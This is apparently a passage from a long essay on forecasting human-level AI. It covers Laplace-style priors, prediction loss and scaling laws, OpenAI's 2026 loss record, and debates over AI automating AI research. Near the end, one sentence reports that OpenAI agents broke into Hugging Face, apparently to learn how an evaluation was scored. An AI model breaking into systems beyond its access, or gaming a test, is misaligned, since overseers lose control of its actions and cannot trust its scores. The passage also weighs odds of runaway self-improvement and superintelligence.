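Davidson's published central estimate is 8% rather than 4% because a calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial. The number of researchers in a typical scientific field grows by about 4% a year, so Davidson counts each 4% of growth as one trial. The number of papers about AI was growing by 11% a year, so each year counts as 2.75 trials. Applying that rate to the whole period since 1956 gives 176 failed trials, with 44 more by 2036. The chance of success by then is 44/519, or a little over 8%. Counting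 trials by growth in computing power instead gives a central estimate of 15%.

The final estimate is an average in which Davidson gives a weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. This comes to about 8% (0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15). The full calculation also adjusts the weights for the failures so far and allows for a later starting date, but these changes make little difference. The low estimate is 1% and the high estimate is 18%. The central estimate rises to 20% by 2100.

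### How wide the range should be

Davidson's formula also shows exactly how uncertain such a forecaster should be. If the median wait is M years, there is a 10% chance of success within M/9 years and a 90% chance within 9M. So the 90% date is always 81 times as far away as the 10% date. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the median wait in 2020 was 363 years, and the 80% range ran from 40 years to more than 3,000.

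McCarthy's two numbers differ by a factor of 100, which is close to the factor of 81 that Laplace's rule gives and much more than the 22 that a single missing idea produces when the rate is known. In early 2004, after 47 failed years, Laplace's rule would have given 10% and 90% points of about 5 years and 430 years. He gave no calculation, so the match is probably luck. But his answer, which sounds like a refusal to forecast, is roughly what a standard rule gives someone who knows only how long the field has been trying. A forecaster who shares Davidson's doubts about Laplace's rule should think five years was too early for the lower end.

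Ideas in AI research have to build on one another, so Davidson tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, as in the gamma model. The yearly chance of human-level AI starts out much lower than in a model that treats research as a series of identical trials, but after about fifty years the two models agree to within a factor of two. By then, as far as the isolated forecaster knows, only one step may be left.

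The more serious problem is that the method ignores how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Today it could easily make them too low. If none of the years since 2020 counts as a success, the same calculation at the end of 2026 gives a 2.6% chance by 2036. Forecasts by people who have followed AI since 2020 differ from that figure because of evidence about existing systems, and a forecaster who accepts that evidence now knows of a possible route to AGI.

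## Prediction loss as a definition of the problem

Developers build a language model by training it to predict text, and they can measure exactly how well it does. If general intelligence comes from better prediction, then the AI problem amounts to lowering one number, the prediction loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of data.

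Prediction loss has a big advantage over Turing's game as a success test, because a computer can measure it without a human judge. But nobody can use it to tell when the problem is solved without knowing how low the loss has to be.

### Measuring a model's surprise

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers turn these probabilities into a score. Suppose a model gives "like" a probability of 1/4 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 1/16 after "I really like".

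1. The model's surprise at a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits. That is 2 bits for "like" and 4 bits for "chocolate".
2. The average is 3 bits per word. This average is the *cross-entropy loss*.
3. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which multiply the figure by 0.693. The loss is then 2.08, and another name for it is *log-perplexity*.
4. *Perplexity* itself is e^2.08, or 8. On average, the model is as unsure as someone guessing between eight equally likely words.

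A better model might give the same two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its average surprise is 2 bits, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4.

### Prediction and compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the first model. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible pair of next words, with each segment's length equal to the pair's probability. "Like chocolate" gets a segment of length 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64, and it takes about six binary digits to point to it. The model's total surprise at the two words is also six bits. With the better model, the segment has length 1/16, and about four digits are enough.

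In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tried this on a megabyte of news articles from 2026, using Qwen3 models released a year earlier. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard program gzip compressed the articles to 3.03 bits per byte, and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) compressed them to 0.60.

The receiver also needs the model, and those figures leave out its size. Including it raises the smallest model's figure from 0.80 bits per byte to 4,801. Greene describes a way around this, in which the sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model and train them in step on the text as it arrives. The compressed length is then the total surprise over training.

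This second way of scoring is closer to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which starts with no data at all. It also penalises a model that needs a trillion words to learn what a child learns from a hundred million. Companies report the loss at the end of training, which doesn't reflect how slowly the model learned.

### Scaling laws

A trained model's loss depends on its size and the amount of data in a regular way. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) gives the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used in 2022:

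L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. DeepMind's fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making the model bigger shrinks the second term and adding data shrinks the third, but the first term is constant.

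OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a forecast made with a law of this kind. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from its own codebase, which was not in the training data. It fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

Few forecasts in AI have gone this well. This one did because the target was a number, the method was already in use, and OpenAI knew how much computing power the training run would take. In the same report, OpenAI said that some of the model's abilities were still hard to predict.

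Scaling laws are less reliable a long way from the data. The first well-known one, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, had no constant like E. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites both laws in terms of computing power, which gives these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 law, no floor | 2022 law, floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.91 |
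| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.05 | 1.74 |

The laws nearly agree at 10²² FLOP, but their predictions differ widely by 10²⁸. Loss must have some floor, because text contains things that nobody could predict, such as a stranger's phone number. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, say that estimating this floor accurately with today's best models would take an infeasible amount of computing. Researchers are therefore much less certain about how much further a model's loss can fall than about how far it has already fallen.

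### The direct approach

Cotra's biological anchors report estimated how much compute human-level AI would take by comparing AI with the brain. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed estimating this from scaling laws instead, which they called the *direct approach*. They reasoned that if a model can write a scientific paper that a judge can't tell from a scientist's, it can do the paper-writing part of a scientist's job.

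The excess L − E measures how easily human text can be told apart from the model's. An ideal judge would know how probable every token is under both the model and a human author. When the judge reads something a person wrote, each token adds L − E on average to the natural logarithm of the odds that the author is human. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 adds ln 100, or about 4.6, so the judge needs about 4.6/(L − E) tokens. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP under the 2022 law, L − E is 0.22, and the judge needs about 20 tokens.

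Real judges are much worse than this, so Epoch included a factor for how much more text they need. Here is the calculation with an invented factor of 50 and a paper 10,000 tokens long:

1. A human judge needs 50 × 4.6/(L − E) tokens to be 100 to 1 sure.
2. For this to be as long as the whole paper, L − E must be 0.023.
3. Under the 2022 law, that takes about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
4. Suppose a developer could afford 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, which is 300,000 times too little.
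5. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate the gap closes in a little over five years, in about 2027.

With an ideal judge, L − E has to be 0.00046. The compute requirement becomes about 4 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the date moves to about 2038 if such fast growth could last that long. The judge's skill, which has nothing to do with AI, changes the requirement by eleven orders of magnitude.

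The date is supposed to be an upper bound, because a model can do useful work long before anyone would mistake it for a person. Mathematicians checked the 3-SAT algorithm without caring whether it read like a human's work. Karnofsky defended the biological anchors in the same way.

The bound is weaker with a human judge. A paper with invented results can look just like one with real results, so a model might fool the judge without being able to do any science. Only the ideal judge, who would notice every statistical difference, rules this out, and that judge gives the much later date. The approach also leaves out physical work, including the experiments the paper describes, and it leaves out any training after the model has learned to predict text.

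### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's *base models*, which have had only the first stage of training, predicting text. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. The loss, given as log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that was producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further capabilities to appear near 0.7.

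These differences are larger than they look. A drop of 0.07 in loss per token makes the true text of a 1,000-token file e⁷⁰ times as probable, or more than 10³⁰ times.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining loss across 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

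A scaling law with a floor would lead a forecaster to expect the opposite. In the table above, each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the distance to the floor, so steady growth in computing power should bring smaller and smaller drops in loss unless something else changes.

### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. In about March 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained a few larger models in quick succession on computing power it already had. If so, the fast rate should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

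Anthropic's figures fit this fairly well. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that METR thinks the company's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic had less catching up to do.

Part of the pattern could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that the record doesn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 180. If the tokenizer splits the file into 200 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer splits it into 180 longer tokens, the loss is 1.00 per token, although the model predicts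 the file just as well. That difference is bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected change in 2024 wouldn't explain a steep fall in 2026, but it could make the earlier decline look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

A third possibility is that AI systems are now improving the training methods. Pachocki wrote in a post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in this stage of training as soon as 2027. If this explains the fall, the fast rate might continue or increase.

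The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. That would help a lot, because it would show whether OpenAI lowered the loss by using more compute or by finding better methods. Testing the same models on other kinds of text would also help, as would results from a few more training runs.

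### Five months to 0.69

METR's line falls by 0.156 a year, so going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take 0.45 years, or a little over five months. At the rate before February 2026, the same drop would take 3.2 years. A forecaster who takes gw's explanation seriously should allow for any time between the two.

This forecast is about a clearly defined quantity and may prove accurate. It can't be extended very far, because a straight line from 0.76 would reach zero in just under five years, and a model with zero loss would have to predict perfectly every name and comment that OpenAI's programmers type.

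Defining the problem as prediction loss doesn't give a date for human-level AI, because nobody has shown that any particular loss corresponds to it. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. We have no reason to think that human-level AI appears at a perplexity of 2 and not at 1.9 or 1.5. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

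Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token of text than even a small version of GPT-3. If human performance sets the right value, machines passed the human level before ChatGPT existed, yet nobody thinks those models were human-level in any other sense.

The alternative is to look for a relation between loss and ability in models that already exist. Encouragingly, Du (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a variety of tasks, as long as they shared their training text, tokenizer and design. On some tasks, models started to do better than random guessing only once their loss fell below a certain threshold. But researchers could find those thresholds only because they had models on both sides of them, so they can't use this method to find the threshold for an ability that no model has yet.

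### Ability at a fixed loss

The relation also fails when companies change what they do after the first stage. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to exceed limits on loss and other measures until they understand their models better.

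*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
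| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o1 and o3 had far more reinforcement learning and scored much higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If someone could show that a certain loss was enough for human-level AI, forecasters could treat the date when models reach that loss as the latest date to expect it, much as in the direct approach. Human-level AI could still arrive much earlier, since other training might produce it first.

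How much ability rises while loss stays the same is a question that someone can measure. In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula of this form:

score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date).

The estimate of c, the yearly rise in scores among models that predict text equally well, was 6.9 points. The best open models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in prediction.

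So even a correct loss threshold would go out of date. Suppose some milestone is 30 points above today's best open model. If loss kept falling, open models would reach the milestone in 2.3 years at the current rate. If loss stayed fixed, they would still reach it in 4.3 years, so a loss that is too high for the milestone this year could be low enough in 2031.

Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed all their effort into the later stages of training. The figure is also an average over just eighteen months. But even at the bottom of the interval, a third of the progress doesn't depend on loss, which is too much for a forecaster to ignore.

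The two measures have also sped up at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best models' scores on the capabilities index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2026 the loss began falling quickly, but METR found no matching change in the capabilities index or in its own.

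METR researchers suggest a possible reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Both tests let models use as many tokens as they need, so a model can do better by improving at either. Someone who relied on loss alone would have missed the rise of reasoning models, and might now expect a jump in ability that hasn't shown up in the indexes.

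### Which text, and which words

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. The Qwen3 model that compressed news articles to 0.60 bits per byte needed 1.87 for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely invented language. OpenAI and Anthropic use different private collections of text, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, not the heights.

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether OpenAI's curve is partly due to measuring on code, because companies have been putting more effort into code. A model trained on much more code would do better on this text without being smarter in general. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and got much the same result each time. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ivanov tested different models. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out collection is small.

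Better data could fix most of this. A harder problem is that loss is an average over all tokens, and some tokens matter far more than others. In a 1,000-token proof, a single token might decide whether the argument works. If one model gives the right token a probability of 1% and another gives it 90%, the difference in surprise is ln 90, or about 4.5. Averaged over the whole proof, that is 0.0045 per token, roughly an eighteenth of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model can therefore get much better at mathematics with little change in its loss, or lower its loss a good deal by getting better at punctuation and variable names.

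Some abilities may not show up in the text. A low loss on surgical textbooks is no evidence that a robot can perform surgery. Low loss also does not show that a system can keep learning for years in the same job, because researchers measure loss on a model that has stopped learning.

Prediction can also require more than human ability. Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers and writes down the product followed by the two primes. The writer only has to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factorise it, which may be beyond any person or computer. A model could do everything people can do and still have a high loss on that text.

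## AI research as a well-defined problem for AI systems

Nobody knows what prediction loss would amount to human-level AI, but anyone with enough computing power can find out whether a new training method lowers the loss. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that may be all the clarity the field needs. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument goes roughly like this:

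1. AI systems now solve well-posed mathematical problems at great speed. (A problem is well posed if someone has stated it exactly and people agree on how to test an answer.)
2. AI research consists mostly of well-posed problems, because a new training method either lowers the loss or doesn't.
3. So AI systems will soon find the methods that today's models lack.
4. Those methods will produce AI that is as good as human experts in every field.
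5. So human-level AI is near, even if people never work out what intelligence is.

Patel supports the last clause by arguing that deep learning has needed little new theory in fifteen years. In this argument, a mind is rather like Simon's house, which is ill structured as a whole but breaks into parts that are each fairly well structured.

### Two prize problems

The best-known example for premise 1 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves:

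∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could either prove that a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever if it starts smooth, or find a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which the flow doesn't stay smooth.

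In September 2026 OpenAI published an answer of the second kind, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed, and a computer checked the proof. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) says that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. Patel estimates that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time thinking to match the total.

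People had supplied the equations, the question and the exact wording of an acceptable answer. They may also have supplied part of the method. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. It states that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many, so only a proof could show that the hypothesis is true. The question was 167 years old when the AI-assisted proof came in November, and mathematicians had always agreed that a valid proof would answer it.

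The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Math 2.0* that problems like these suit AI because people agree on what counts as a correct proof, finding one requires no experiments in the physical world, and AI can learn from a large, high-quality literature.

Checking a proof still takes work when nobody has put it into a form a computer can read. On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results, many with formal versions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

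Tao also says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after people have applied massive amounts of computing to them. Announcements tend to list successes, so outsiders can't tell how often attempts fail. There is therefore very good evidence that AI can solve some famous problems quickly, but weaker evidence that it will solve a particular problem someone needs solved. Patel's argument can still hold despite many failures, as long as AI can solve enough of the problems in AI research.

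### Proving and asking

Toby Ord thinks success at proofs leaves out much of what mathematicians do. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he writes that people have been automating mathematics for more than a century and that automated proof is a further step. In a passage Patel quotes, Ord finds hardly any sign so far that AI can pose important questions or open up new areas of mathematics.

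Patel counters that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Patel agrees that they matter more in mathematics than proofs do, since inventing group theory was worth more than finding how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. But mathematicians want understanding, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works, so working through thousands of small conjectures would be much more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

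Patel's example is the transformer design. Many researchers knew before its publication in 2017 that attention, a way of passing information between distant parts of a text, made training easier to run in parallel. AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If that is right, the missing step was to combine known parts and test the result, which AI systems now do well.

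This is a good reply to the claim that AI must found new fields before it can improve itself. But the example benefits from hindsight. In 2015 attention was one promising component among many, and nobody had a list of combinations worth testing that included the right one. The reply also depends on premise 2, that AI research is more like proving than like asking.

### Which research tasks AI can do

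In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

A second OpenAI report, in November, estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

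| Task | Period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August to October | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and such a change could double the success rate by itself. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks in March were easy, the success rate would be 23%. If researchers learned to delegate better and 72% of the tasks in October were easy, the rate would be 46%, even if the agents hadn't improved at all. The agents almost certainly did improve in 2026, but the doubling doesn't measure by how much.

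The last two rows don't fit premise 2 well. Code that runs a model has about as clear a test as anything in AI research, since its outputs are either right or wrong and its speed can be measured. Spotting trouble in a training run seems more a matter of judgement, yet the agents succeeded at it three times as often. The tasks may have differed in difficulty as well as kind, so this isn't a fair test of whether clear tasks are easier for AI. But it does show that current systems can fail at a well-posed task most of the time.

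The same figures also raise doubts about some sceptics' views. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI across many chips, but that this will not make them dramatically different in nature. On this view, AI takes over the engineering while people still come up with the ideas. The 25% figure suggests that AI has yet to take over some of the engineering.

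Evidence about ideas comes mostly from interviews. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped to generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. These are a few people's impressions, and "helped to generate" is vague, but they are evidence against a firm division in which AI does the engineering and people supply the ideas.

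### The pace at Anthropic

Success at separate tasks may not speed up progress overall. To look for an overall effect, METR sent staff into Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

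The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis using models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, the pace rose from 1.0 to 2.0, with 0.8 of the increase coming from AI and 0.2 from everything else. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

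Readers can't check the attribution to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and some experts had expected much less. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

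The result covers only "well-specified tasks", and an index made from tests with clear answers can't show whether AI is also getting better at work without them. Epoch AI similarly warned that the acceleration that began with reasoning models in 2024 may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. So METR's finding is good evidence that AI can speed up progress towards clear targets, but it provides much less evidence about premise 4.

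### Experiments need scarce computing power

A mathematician's agents can think about a proof without running anything else. To find out whether a training method works, somebody has to train a model, and companies have only so many chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to estimate how much this holds research back:

1. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If each factor used to supply half the growth, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, then doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.
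2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour, L, and compute for experiments, X. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to √(L × X). If X doesn't speed up, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.
3. Allowing for uncertainty in step 1, the rate has to rise two- to threefold, which takes four to nine times the labour.
4. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the old amount.

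Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. Cotra says the calculation is very uncertain, but it shows how AI could make researchers ten times as productive while only doubling the pace of progress.

Because of the square root, scarce computing power slows progress but never stops it completely. With a hundred times the original labour, algorithms would improve ten times as fast, if we ignore the fourth step. But if labour can't replace experiments beyond some point, the formula overestimates the speedup. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate methods, ten of which work, and a company has enough chips to test 100 a month. Testing at random finds a method that works about once every ten months, however many agents write the code. A researcher who could narrow the list to 500 without losing any of the ten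 would find two a month with the same chips.

In that example, good judgement about what to test is worth a twentyfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's researchers complained that their agents lacked this judgement. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar view from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines. He said that a model can write far more code than a person without making the person a hundred times as productive, because research stalls wherever the model is weakest.

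### Tests that come late

Unlike the validity of a proof, the result of a training experiment can change with scale, so a method that fails in a small experiment may succeed in a large one. For example, if the excess loss is 2 × C^(−0.10) under method A and 3 × C^(−0.15) under method B, where C is compute in some convenient unit, then B is worse than A below about 3,300 units of compute and better above that.

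| Compute C | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Method B overtakes A only when C passes about 3,300. An AI system limited to experiments of up to 100 units would therefore reject B, the better method at large scale, even though every test gave a correct result. Researchers can partly avoid this mistake by fitting curves to several small runs and comparing the slopes, but small runs leave the slopes uncertain.

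Some of the abilities that researchers think are missing would take even longer to test. The times below are rough guesses:

| Goal | A direct test | Wait for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from less data | Loss after training on 100 million words | Days |
| Learning on the job | Quality of work after a year in the job | A year |
| Inventing useful concepts | Whether other researchers take them up | Years or decades |

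In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. For example, the best-known use of Bernhard Riemann's 1854 work on curved spaces, in Einstein's theory of gravity, came about sixty years later. AI companies might replace slow tests with simulations, such as one that runs through a year of office work in an afternoon. They would then need to check that the simulation rewards the same abilities as the real office, and there is no quick test for that either.

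### When a measure comes apart from the goal

Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that improving a measure is the easy part, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, including the loss on text kept out of training, how quickly a system masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how fast a system trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

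Patel's better argument is that AI improvements made for one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models became useful in many other fields. A measure needn't capture everything people mean by intelligence if the changes that raise scores on it usually improve the other abilities too.

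That has happened often enough to take seriously, but the history of reasoning models also supports Wu. OpenAI's o1 and o3 predicted text about as well as GPT-4o but were far more capable. A research programme that kept only the methods that lowered the loss would have rejected them. Somebody had to decide that loss was no longer the only thing worth measuring. Patel's list of measures would have shown the improvement, but whoever draws up such a list is doing part of the job that the argument assumed AI would do.

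The relativity test has a similar problem. Einstein checked his theory against a small oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers reported in 1859. A system limited to text from before 1700 would lack that data and might fail for that reason, so whoever runs the test has to decide what failure means.

Patel admits that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit videos. Premise 4 holds only if systems with narrow skill at AI research find methods that remove this unevenness. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra told Patel that this could fail if models became extremely good at everything people put into a test but remained worse at tasks in the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely, because training on some tasks already improves performance on others.

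Tao calls mathematical problem-solving a proxy for more valuable long-term goals, and says the proxy was largely accurate while solutions were scarce. Now that AI can produce solutions in bulk, he thinks that pursuing only solutions does active harm. In AI research, too, a test that has guided human researchers well for years may become misleading once a million agents are trying to do well on it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seem to have done so mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored.

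Wu also worried about data. Patel cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mostly through filtering and computer-generated text, which don't require experts in other subjects. This suggests that AI researchers, human or not, can supply much of what the first stage of training needs. The finding applies less to the later stages, where someone has to set tasks in law or medicine and decide what counts as a good answer.

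### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Two forecasters who accept much of the same evidence still disagree about how far AI research can run on its own. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave 10% to 20%.

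Their main disagreement is about a *software-only singularity*, in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed while AI systems find ways to use both more efficiently. These improvements make the systems better at finding further improvements, over many rounds. Erdil described the result as something like ten years of progress in six months, and said the evidence so far doesn't justify high confidence in it.

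Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects remaining weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that. This assumes that better software can find the missing methods with the computers already available. Erdil's doubts fit the view that much of the remaining progress needs more chips or more data from the world, which faster thinking doesn't produce.

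That one difference can change a forecast substantially. Suppose both forecasters gave a 70% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If one gave a 75% chance that runaway improvement would then follow in time, and the other gave 25%, their overall probabilities of runaway improvement would be 53% and 18%, close to the figures they gave Patel.

Kokotajlo and Erdil both said that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge. In one sense they are right, because evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under Erdil's would move someone from 20% to 50%. They also agreed that either figure is high enough for governments to need a serious plan. Paul Christiano, who suggested the prosaic route to AI, falls between them, with a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless companies slow down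 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

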